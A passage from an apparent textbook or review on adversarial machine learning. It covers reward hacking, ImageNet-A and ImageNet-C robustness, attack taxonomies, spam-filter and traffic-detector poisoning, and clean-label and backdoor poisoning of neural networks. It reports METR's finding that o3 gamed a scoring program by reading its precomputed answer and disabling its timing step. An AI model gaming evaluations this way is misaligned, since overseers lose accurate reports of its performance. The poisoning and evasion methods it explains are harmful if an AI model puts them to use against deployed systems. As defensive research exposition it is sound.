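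The effect definition is better for measuring a classifier because whether an example meets it depends only on the input. Intent matters for explaining an incident or deciding who is responsible. Manheim similarly defines failures involving several automated systems in a way that neither requires malice nor rules it out. One of his examples is an electricity market that sets prices with a known optimisation method. The owner of a power plant can time its maintenance to raise prices, as Enron legally did. Closing the plant at the same time for an ordinary repair could have the same effect.

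### Why reward hacking is not an adversarial example

The formal definition of an adversarial example doesn't apply to reward hacking. An agent chooses a behaviour a to make a reward R̂(a) as large as possible, where R̂ is the designers' attempt to measure what they really want, R(a). The agent hacks the reward when

R̂(a) is high but R(a) is low.

An agent scored on whether its output is in order can get full marks by returning an empty list, which is useless to anyone who needs a list sorted. This reward hack involves no image, perturbation or label. It also gives the agent an excellent score, whereas an adversarial example raises the model's loss.

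Reward hacking resembles an adversarial attack more closely if the reward function is treated as the classifier and the agent as the attacker. For example, a program that checks whether a list is in order classifies outputs as "correct" or "incorrect", and it wrongly classifies an empty list as "correct". If the reward comes from a neural network, the agent may learn outputs that exploit the same kind of weakness as an image attack. These outputs still don't have to stay close to an original, so they don't meet the formal definition of an adversarial example.

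METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, documented a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor and scored the program on speed and correctness. In one run, o3's code searched the memory of the running test for the answer the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled a step the scoring program needed to time the code accurately.

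METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% on a larger, more varied set. A likely reason is that the model could usually see how the first set was scored. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, the answer was no all ten times.

The developers didn't intend this failure and no outsider caused it, so it counts as unintended. Unlike a failure caused by fog, however, it arose from training, which rewarded the model for high scores and led it to exploit a weakness in the scoring. Manheim argues that such failures are generally to be expected because a measure that tracks the real goal in ordinary conditions tends to track it less well at the extremes, and strong optimisation pushes a system towards them.

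### Photographs that nobody altered

Natural adversarial examples are the hardest entry to classify by intent. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe them as inputs that testers find by hard negative mining, which means searching a large collection for cases that the model gets wrong. The search is deliberate, but it only reveals errors that the model already makes on unaltered images. Whether the failure is intentional therefore depends on what the searcher does with the image. A developer can add it to the training data, and an attacker can upload it to get past a filter.

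Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built the best-known collection, ImageNet-A, for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes, removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and hand-picked 7,500 clear pictures from the rest. This selection guaranteed that the ResNet-50 would misclassify all of them, but networks that had played no part in it also did badly. A DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, some 90 points below what its accuracy on ordinary photographs would suggest. Different networks therefore made many of the same mistakes, probably because they relied on the same misleading clues, such as colour, texture or background.

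Larger and more varied training data changed this quickly. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images. It matched a ResNet-101 on the standard ImageNet test, at 76.2%, but scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A, where the ResNet scored 2.7%. By 2025, Meta's Perception Encoder, a model of the same general type, scored about 93% on ImageNet-A, and a classifier built on Meta's DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, scored about 87%.

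These figures overstate the progress a little. Hendrycks and colleagues selected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a newer model with different weaknesses starts with an advantage. Repeating the search against the Perception Encoder would produce a new set on which it scored close to zero, since it misclassifies more than 500 photographs even in the old set. The newer models are also trained on such large web collections that some may have been trained on a few of the test photographs. Still, these effects alone are far too small to explain a rise from 2% to about 90%.

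Models have become much better at classifying unusual photographs, but without special training they have not improved comparably against deliberate attacks. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust CLIP* that L-infinity perturbations of 2/255, half the customary ImageNet budget, reduced the original CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to about zero.

### Fog, blur and other common corruptions

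ImageNet-C tests networks on photographs with ordinary kinds of damage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test images. The corruptions include random noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The corruptions don't depend on the network being tested.

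Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet, the early deep network. For corruption c, let E(s, c) be the network's error rate at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = [ sum of E(s, c) over the five severities ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ].

A network's corruption error is its error rate under one type of corruption, divided by AlexNet's and multiplied by 100. The mean over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. For example, AlexNet's error rate under Gaussian noise averages about 89%, so a network with an error rate of 44.5% under the same noise has a corruption error of 50.

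In 2019 a ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, which corresponds to an average error rate of about 61% on corrupted images, compared with about 24% on undamaged ones. Much of its advantage over AlexNet came from being more accurate on undamaged images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the corruptions added to each network's ordinary error rate. By that measure the ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, which means that corruption reduced the two networks' accuracy by about the same amount.

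The 2025 DINOv3 classifier has an mCE of about 20, which corresponds to an average error rate of roughly 16%. As with ImageNet-A, most of the gain came without training against attacks.

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A both measure how networks perform without an adversary. Each ImageNet-C image is a perturbed version of an original, so a foggy photograph that the network gets wrong is adversarial by effect if a person can still recognise it. The formal definition doesn't cover ImageNet-A photographs, because they have no original or perturbation.

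### Do errors in random noise explain adversarial examples?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that unintended and intended failures have one source. Take an image x that a network classifies correctly, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Suppose the network gets a small share μ of these noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of

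−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from the original image, where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier for randomised smoothing. This is the smoothing radius σΦ⁻¹(p) with p = 1 − μ. There it was the distance within which a smoothed classifier's answer could not change, and here it estimates how close an ordinary classifier's nearest error lies.

For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a length of about σ√d = 0.1 × 388 = 38.8, or 167 times as much. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, moves each value by about a sixth of a brightness level. Because of this geometry, an attacker can find an error very close to the photograph even if there is no unusual cluster of errors nearby.

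The formula also gives the random error rate a classifier must stay below to be safe from attack. At σ = 0.1, a flat boundary lies beyond the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 only if the error rate is below Φ(−5), about three in ten million. For the ImageNet budget of 2, the rate must be below Φ(−20), or about 10⁻⁸⁹, which no test with random noise could confirm. After 10,000 noisy copies without an error, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.03%, and a flat boundary with that rate would be 0.34 away.

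This also explains a result that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013. Noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in two MNIST networks, though adversarial examples were at an average distance of about 1.6 for one and 1.8 for the other. With a flat boundary 1.6 away, such noise would cause an error less than once in 10⁵⁷ attempts.

Real boundaries are not exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the distances at which PGD found errors in trained networks, and the two roughly agreed. They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy images are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Any other boundary shape puts errors at least as close as a flat one does.

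The theorem is about noisy images, however, and an attacker usually starts from a clean one. A classifier could be right on every image within a distance of 38 of a photograph and wrong on every image beyond it. It would misclassify nearly all the noisy copies in the example above, but an attacker limited to an L2 change of 2 could not make it misclassify the original. Such a classifier satisfies the theorem, so the theorem alone does not imply that errors in noise put adversarial examples next to clean photographs. That conclusion also depends on the measurements, which were made on particular networks.

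Another objection is that corruptions differ. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise both helped against noise and most kinds of blur but made networks worse in fog and at low contrast. Noise changes fine detail, while fog and contrast mostly change broad areas of light and dark. Ford and colleagues had seen the same losses in fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues' argument links adversarial examples to errors in noise fairly well, but it gives little reason to expect protection against attackers to help with bad weather. CLIP shows the reverse pattern, scoring high on unusual photographs but near zero under attack.

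Later experiments support a modest version of the link. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that adversarial training can improve average performance on corrupted images if the perturbation budget is chosen for that purpose. Standard budgets are usually too large.

Ford and colleagues' practical advice, to use accuracy in noise as an easy first check on any new defence, holds up better than their broader claim. They tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that these had not improved accuracy in noise either. Adding noise requires no gradients, so a defence that only hides its gradients gains nothing in this test.

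### What changes when someone is trying to cause the failure

With no attacker, the important figure is usually how often the system fails in normal use. An attacker makes it important whether any failure is within reach:

- Average case: the probability that C(x + δ) ≠ y when δ comes from a stated distribution, such as sensor noise.
- Worst case: whether C(x + δ) ≠ y for any δ in the perturbation set S.

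Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. The CIFAR-10 network had 61% accuracy under one random rotation and shift but 3% under the worst of 775. An insurer needs the average-case figure to estimate how many accidents to expect, while a bank needs the worst-case figure to judge whether a fraudster can get through.

A rare failure is more dangerous when an attacker can find it and repeat it. Suppose a classifier fails on one noisy image in 100,000. Cars that photograph a million signs will have about ten failures, scattered over different places and times, and the next frame from the camera will often correct them. An attacker who can submit images to the same classifier needs about 100,000 tries on average to find one failure, and can then resubmit that image whenever it is useful. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, it will fail every time.

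Attackers also respond to defences. When a blurring filter was used against Xiao and colleagues' warped digits, including the filter in the attack's calculation was enough to defeat it. Fog doesn't change in response to how a classifier was trained. A fixed collection such as ImageNet-C can therefore remain a fair test of fog for years, as long as developers don't tune their networks to it, but a set of adversarial images becomes a poor test of security as soon as someone designs a defence around it.

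Reward hacking doesn't fit neatly into the division between intended attacks and unintended failures. Nobody attacks the system, but the agent's training searches for weaknesses in the reward and may find new ones after the designers fix the old ones. Average-case testing is therefore as unreliable here as it is against a human attacker. The choice of testing method depends more on whether some process is searching for the system's errors than on whether anyone intends harm.

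### Intent in standards and law

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves out design flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". It therefore covers the sign tilted by a vandal but not the one tilted by a lorry. A security standard needs some such limit, but an organisation that followed only this taxonomy would have no category for ImageNet-A or ImageNet-C.

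An intentional attack doesn't always involve unauthorised access. Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that seven of their eleven attacks, including perturbation attacks and poisoning, violate no traditional technical notion of access. Someone who submits an altered X-ray uses the system as any customer would, without a stolen password or special privileges. Laws against unauthorised access to computers may therefore be hard to apply to these attacks. The case for applying them is clearer when someone plants malicious code in a shared model, but the paper leaves open whether US computer-crime law would apply, and whether a developer who unknowingly used the model would be liable to customers.

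*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, available in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, covers both kinds of failure in high-risk systems. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. It defines adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

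The Act therefore uses the design definition. If an attacker and a faulty sensor produced the same image, the attacker's would come under paragraph 5 and the sensor's under paragraph 4. The word "unauthorised" in paragraph 5 is awkward, because an attacker may be entitled to submit images. But the paragraph lists adversarial examples among the threats, so it more naturally means that permission to use a system doesn't include permission to subvert it.

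Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements if it is subject to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant conditions there. This does not extend to Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness, so a company that used this route would still have to deal with errors caused by fog, blur or a bent post.

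None of these duties applies yet. The same regulation postponed Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the car's sign classifier, because road vehicles have their own approval rules, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles.

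It also remains unclear how much resilience will be enough, because Article 15 sets no perturbation norm or budget and no minimum robust accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that companies have a strong reason to adopt the EU's harmonised technical standards, since a company that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management.

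## Attacks through training data and attacks through test inputs

The defence against an attack depends on which data the attacker can reach. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack does not affect training. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues introduced both terms in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) while studying systems such as spam filters and intrusion detectors. These systems often retrain on the messages they receive, so anyone who can send a message may be able to change what they learn.

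### The three axes of the Berkeley taxonomy

The Berkeley group describes each attack by three properties:

- Influence: whether the attack is causative or exploratory.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted as harmless, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack can use any input from a broad class, such as any spam message that gets through.

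The three axes, with two options each, give eight classes of attack. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with four attacks on a spam filter, each with a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages containing the words of a planned spam, so that the retrained filter lets the spam through | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
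| Exploratory | Replace typical spam words with less common synonyms | Send spam in the victim's name, so that bounced messages and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

In a causative integrity attack, a spammer can turn the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words are present can't tell the two apart.

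The flooded inbox is a poor example of an attack on machine learning, because the filter may classify every message correctly. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system. They suspect that attackers who want to disrupt a service but can't influence its training have easier methods.

The security-violation axis relies on inputs being either harmful or harmless, which doesn't suit a traffic-sign classifier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) instead defines integrity and availability violations by their effect on normal operation. Under this definition, noise that makes a car misread one stop sign is an integrity attack, because the classifier still works for everyone else. Mislabelled training photographs that make the classifier unreliable on all signs are an availability attack.

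In the Berkeley taxonomy, a "targeted" attack aims to make particular inputs fail, whereas in most work on adversarial examples it aims to produce a particular wrong answer. An attack meant to get one particular stop sign misread as anything else is therefore targeted only in the Berkeley sense. Biggio and Roli avoid the confusion by treating attack specificity and error specificity as separate properties.

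### The game between attacker and defender

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) extended the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper with the same title as the later NIST report. They added privacy as a third security violation, for attacks that extract confidential information from a model. They also described an attack as a game with four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
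2. The attacker, who may know H, chooses two procedures: A_train, which corrupts training data, and A_eval, which corrupts the data used to evaluate the model.
3. The defender collects training data D_train, including any corruption from A_train, and trains the model f = H(D_train).
4. The model makes predictions on the evaluation data D_eval, including any corruption from A_eval, and the evaluator compares each prediction f(x) with the right answer y.

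For the traffic-sign classifier, H includes the network design, the loss function and the training method. Adding mislabelled stop signs to the training set is an example of A_train, and applying projected gradient descent to the camera's images is an example of A_eval.

An exploratory attacker doesn't use A_train, so the attack can't affect f. A causative attacker influences f indirectly, through D_train. Causative attacks are usually harder to plan because the attacker has to predict how a change to the data will affect the trained model.

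The attacker can still mount a white-box attack even though they choose A_eval in step 2, before the model exists. In the 2010 version of the game, A_eval is a procedure that can take the trained model and its training data as inputs, so the attacker can decide in advance to run projected gradient descent on whatever network the defender trains. If the attacker can't see inside the model, A_eval can send it queries and use the answers, which Barreno and colleagues call probing.

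A defence can fail if its designer wrongly assumes that the attacker won't respond to it. Barreno and colleagues discuss a 2004 method by Dalvi and colleagues that makes this assumption. It adjusts a classifier to account for the attacker's best changes against the original version, but not for new attacks on the adjusted one. The adjusted classifier also misclassifies some unaltered inputs that the original got right, because it is designed for attackers who always make the best possible changes.

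Many defenders retrain their models repeatedly. If a defender retrains every week, the attacker can observe each new model and adjust the next batch of corrupted data. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that continuous training may make causative attacks easier, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

### How "exploratory" came to mean evasion

The first definition of an exploratory attack was about finding things out. Later definitions are about which data the attacker can change.

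| Year | Source | Causative attack | Exploratory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Barreno and colleagues | Alters training through influence over the training data | Leaves training alone and discovers information, for example by probing or offline analysis |
| 2010 | Barreno and colleagues | Influences learning through control over training data | Exploits misclassifications without affecting training |
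| 2011 | Huang, Joseph and colleagues | Same as in 2006 | Leaves training alone and discovers information about the model or its training data, for example by probing |
| 2017 | Biggio and Roli | The attacker can manipulate training and test data | The attacker can manipulate only test data |
| 2023 | Kotyan | Same as in 2017 | Same as in 2017 |

Exploratory attacks have included evasion, which means getting a trained model to misclassify an input, from the start. The 2006 taxonomy treated evasion as discovering an intrusion that the system overlooks. The 2011 definition still describes exploratory attacks as discovering information, but the game in the same paper requires only that the attacker not use A_train, the procedure for influencing the training data.

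The newer wording had appeared by 2014. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes exploratory attacks as affecting only test data, but still includes exploratory attacks on privacy. In 2017, Biggio and Roli wrote that causative and exploratory attacks were "more commonly known as" poisoning and evasion. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) uses "exploratory" in both senses. It treats "evasive or exploratory" attacks as one category, then adds that evasive attacks can also be exploratory when the attacker wants information about the model.

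The two definitions classify attacks that extract information differently. Suppose someone sends thousands of ordinary photographs to a sign classifier and uses its outputs to train a copy. The 2006 definition clearly covers this as probing, but the later one may not, since choosing unaltered photographs arguably doesn't count as manipulating test data. If someone instead downloads the model and studies its parameters to learn whose photographs trained it, the attack is exploratory under the 2006 definition, which includes offline analysis, but fits neither of the later categories because the attacker manipulates no data.

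Kotyan's separate classification by strategy lists model copying, data poisoning, evasion and replacement of the model file. The classification by influence therefore adds little to that list.

Evading a model is worth separating from learning about it. Rubinstein's Berkeley thesis, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, treats poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality as three kinds of attack. Rubinstein studied attackers who can only query a classifier and want a nearly minimal change that evades it. If one of the classifier's two classes forms a convex region, such an attacker can sometimes succeed with relatively few queries, while working out the whole boundary can take far more. The number of queries also depends on the norm. If the inputs that the classifier flags form the convex region, the attacker can search efficiently under L1, but getting close to the smallest L2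 change can take exponentially many queries.

### Whether a causative attacker must also control test data

Biggio and Roli write that a causative attacker "can manipulate both training and test data". If this were a strict requirement, it would exclude the mislabelled sign photographs. Huang, Joseph and colleagues explain more clearly that a causative attacker can also use A_eval, but in some attacks may control only the training data.

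The 2014 paper similarly says that a causative attack "may" manipulate both training and test data. Kotyan's wording nearly matches that of Biggio and Roli, whose paper Kotyan recommends as further reading. "Both" is therefore most likely an upper limit on what a causative attacker can manipulate, not a requirement. A simpler criterion is whether the attack influences training, which covers the mislabelled photographs as well as backdoors, where the attacker plants a response during training and later triggers it with a test input.

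"Poisoning" can be a narrower term than "causative". *Security Matters* (2018) calls poisoning one typical class of causative attack. Its causative category also includes an attack that retrains a finished model on extra data so that the model responds to a hidden trigger.

### A few arbitrary points or small changes to many

An attacker's ability to change data also needs a limit, and Huang, Joseph and colleagues describe two common ones. In the insertion model, the attacker controls only a few data points but can make them anything. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited degree.

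Suppose the training set has n images and δᵢ is the change to image i. The two models are then:

- Insertion: δᵢ is non-zero for at most k images, with no limit on its size.
- Alteration: any δᵢ may be non-zero, but its size has a limit, such as ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every image.

In a set of 10,000 photographs of signs, an insertion attacker might replace 100 with arbitrary pictures, while an alteration attacker might change all 10,000, shifting each pixel value by at most 8/255.

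An insertion limit works like an L0 budget that counts whole images instead of pixels. The usual norm-bounded attack is an alteration model applied to D_eval, because the attacker may change every test image by up to ε. An alteration model can also limit the total change across the dataset. The attacker may then concentrate all of the allowed change in a few images, which makes the attack more like insertion.

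The application usually determines which model fits. Insertion fits spam because a spammer can write whole messages but can't edit other people's mail. The spammer still can't control a message's route, its exact arrival time or the information that mail servers add on the way.

For insertion, Kearns and Li proved a general limit on learning in 1993. As Barreno and colleagues explain, an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε if

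β ≥ ε/(1 + ε).

An attacker who controls just under 1% of the examples can therefore rule out a guaranteed error rate of 1%. This is a worst-case result, and an attack on a particular system can do more or less damage.

### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested an insertion attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes is a statistical word counter, not a neural network, so the attack is easy to follow in detail. The filter gives each word the score

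a / (a + b),

where a is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word and b is the share of legitimate emails that do. A correction keeps words with little evidence from getting extreme scores. SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words in a message, then labels the message legitimate, unsure or spam.

The attacker sends spam emails that contain an entire dictionary. Someone labelling them correctly would mark them as spam, and the filter then learns to treat every word in them as a sign of spam. If the filter blocks enough legitimate mail, the victim may turn it off and see the attacker's advertisements.

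Rare words are the most vulnerable. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and "trombone" appears in ten legitimate emails and no spam. Its score is 0 before the correction. After 101 dictionary emails, a is 101/5,101 and b is still 10/5,000, so the score rises to 0.91. A common word that appears in 3,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate emails scores about 0.43 both before and after the attack. Any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, but most messages contain several, so an attack on all of them works well.

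Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and compared attack emails built from two word lists. One list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other held the 90,000 most common words in posts on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage, but Nelson and colleagues judged that it also left most users with no reason to keep the filter.

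The 1% figure understates the attack because the emails were very long. At 204 emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar units of text) as the original training set, so the attacker supplied about 86% of all tokens. The measured size of the attack, like a perturbation budget, depends on the unit used.

In the Berkeley taxonomy, the dictionary attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. The filter blocks legitimate emails that other people sent and that the attacker didn't alter.

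In a targeted version, the attacker tries to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words that the bid is likely to include. With 300 attack emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small filters with and without each new email, then discards the email if including it causes too many additional errors on a set of known messages. On average, each dictionary email caused at least 6.8 more legitimate messages out of 50 to lose their correct label, while each ordinary spam email caused at most 4.4. In a small test, the defence caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack because that attack affects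 a future email that the defender doesn't yet have.

A second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to the training data. The filter no longer marked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox.

### Hiding a flood from a traffic detector

The alteration model suits systems that monitor traffic volumes on a computer network. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood part of a network with traffic. They used data from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 sites. Each data point lists the traffic on 54 links over a five-minute interval, so a week yields 2,016 data points.

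The detector models normal traffic with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It keeps four of these directions and treats variation along them as normal. It raises an alarm when those directions leave too much of the traffic in a new data point unexplained.

An attacker can exploit this by making the traffic on a chosen route vary more before the real attack. Suppose the traffic on two links varies independently, with variances of 9 and 1, and the detector keeps one direction. It keeps the first link, so a jump of 5 units on the second leaves a remainder of 5 and may raise an alarm. If the attacker adds irregular traffic that raises the second link's variance to 16, the retrained detector keeps the second link instead, and the same jump leaves no remainder.

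Rubinstein and colleagues call the added traffic chaff. In their more effective method, the attacker adds chaff when traffic at the point of entry is already above average, which exaggerates the existing peaks. The attacker needs to know the traffic at only one site.

The attacker can't insert a new data point, because each five-minute period already exists and contains other people's traffic. In this threat model the attacker can only add traffic, not delay or remove it, so the total added over the week is the L1 norm of the alteration. Limiting the average increase in traffic therefore sets an L1 budget.

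Huang, Joseph and colleagues report that the detector missed 3.67% of floods without chaff and 28% when chaff increased average traffic on the affected links by 10%. The first published results showed a rise from 4% to 24% for the same increase in traffic. Chaff therefore made floods six to eight times as likely to escape detection, although most still triggered an alarm.

An attacker can do better with what Rubinstein and colleagues call the Boiling Frog attack, adding a little chaff in the first week and more each week after that. In their tests, the detector retrained weekly after discarding any data points that the previous week's model had flagged. Small increases mostly escaped this check and shifted the next model's estimate of normal traffic, allowing larger increases later. Increasing the volume by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evasion.

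The traffic attack is causative, targeted and aimed at integrity. Unlike the sender of dictionary emails, the attacker acts in both phases, adding chaff during training and then launching the flood.

PCA is vulnerable because it relies on variance, which a few extreme values can change greatly. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested Antidote, a detector that uses a different alarm threshold and a version of PCA that is less sensitive to extreme values. Antidote performed about as well as the original PCA detector on clean data, and chaff that increased traffic by 10% only slightly reduced its performance.

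## What changes to the training data can achieve

SpamBayes and the network-traffic detector are simple enough for an attacker to predict how added data will change them. A deep network is harder to predict, because training adjusts millions of parameters together. Researchers have still changed training data to lower a network's general accuracy, to cause an error on one chosen image and to plant a hidden response to a trigger. Lowering general accuracy may require control of nearly the whole training set, while adding one image can be enough to cause an error on a chosen image.

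### Poisoning as two nested problems

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. Let D be the clean training data, D_p(δ) the attacker's data after a change δ, and V a set of ordinary labelled images. An attacker who wants errors everywhere solves

maximise over δ in Δ: L(θ*, V), where

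θ* = the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ D_p(δ)).

The second line is ordinary training on the clean and poisoned data together. Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. Adversarial training reverses the two levels, with the attack as the inner problem and training as the outer one.

An attacker who wants particular wrong answers, and no other damage, solves

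minimise over δ in Δ: L(θ*, V) + L(θ*, V_t),

with the same θ*. V_t holds the inputs under attack, labelled with the answers that the attacker wants. The term for V keeps the network accurate on everything else, so that its owner notices nothing. In a backdoor attack, every image in V_t contains the trigger.

Both problems are much harder than a test-time attack. At test time θ is fixed, so a white-box attacker can compute the slope of the loss for every pixel directly. A poisoned pixel affects the loss on V only through θ*, so the attacker also needs to know how changing that pixel will shift θ*. This is easy for a model that learns only the average brightness m of n photographs, because adding a photograph of brightness v moves the average by (v − m)/(n + 1). A deep network has no such formula. Implicit differentiation gives the shift in principle, but it uses the second derivatives of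 the training loss, and a network with a million parameters has a trillion of them. To check a candidate exactly, the attacker has to train the network again, so a 20-step search could take 20 training runs, while a 20-step test-time attack by projected gradient descent needs 20 gradient computations. The attacker may also not know the clean data, the network's design or its random starting values.

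Newer attacks therefore approximate the inner problem. Geiping and colleagues choose δ so that the training gradient on the poisoned images points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's loss. Each ordinary training step on those images then also lowers the attacker's loss.

### Lowering accuracy on everything

The simplest way to lower accuracy is to give some training images the wrong labels. Flipping labels at random does far less harm than flipping the best set, but finding that set is NP-hard, so attackers use heuristics. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 finding by Steinhardt and colleagues that control of 3% of the training set could lower accuracy by 11 points even under strong defences. That experiment used a linear classifier, however, so the result is weak evidence about deep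 networks.

Other attacks keep every label correct and change nearly every training image very slightly, which can give the network an easier clue to the label than the object itself. Suppose the attacker adds one fixed random pattern of +8/255 and −8/255 changes to every stop sign in the training set, and a different pattern to each other class. The pattern has an L2 length of 1.74. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, ordinary pictures typically vary by only about 0.25 along the pattern's direction. The pattern therefore stands out by about seven standard deviations, and a network can reach a low training loss by relying on it. Signs on the road don't carry the pattern, so the network has learned little that helps it recognize them.

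Published attacks compute the changes instead of drawing them at random. DeepConfuse trains a second network to generate them, and Fowl and colleagues use Geiping and colleagues' gradient alignment method. Both attacks can lower the accuracy of deep networks, but they require an attacker who can alter a large share of the training images. If half the images stay clean, the network can still learn from those. Cinà and colleagues consider this requirement too demanding for most real attackers and leave open whether such attacks can seriously damage deep networks in practice. It is more reasonable for someone who publishes the images, such as a photographer who wants to make a whole collection useless for training and alters it before posting.

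A general fall in accuracy is also easy to notice, because developers test on clean images before they deploy a network.

### One chosen image, with every label correct

Shafahi and colleagues attack a single test image and leave accuracy on other images almost unchanged. The attacker can't alter the test image or control the labels. A human reviewer would label every poisoned image correctly.

The attack uses the network's features, f(x), which are the outputs of the layer just before the final one. The attacker picks a target image t, say of a fish, and a base image b from the class that the network should wrongly report, say a dog. The poisoned image is

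p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂².

The β term keeps p looking like the dog, and the other term moves p's features close to those of the fish, which is why the method is called feature collision. A reviewer labels p "dog". Training then shifts the boundary until p is on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too because its features are nearly the same.

In the main experiment, the victim trained only the final layer of a pretrained Inception v3 network, using 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poisoned image. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this for 1,099 target images and succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The attack also worked every time when no pixel value could change by more than 2 brightness levels. The success rate was perfect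 partly because the final layer had more features (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

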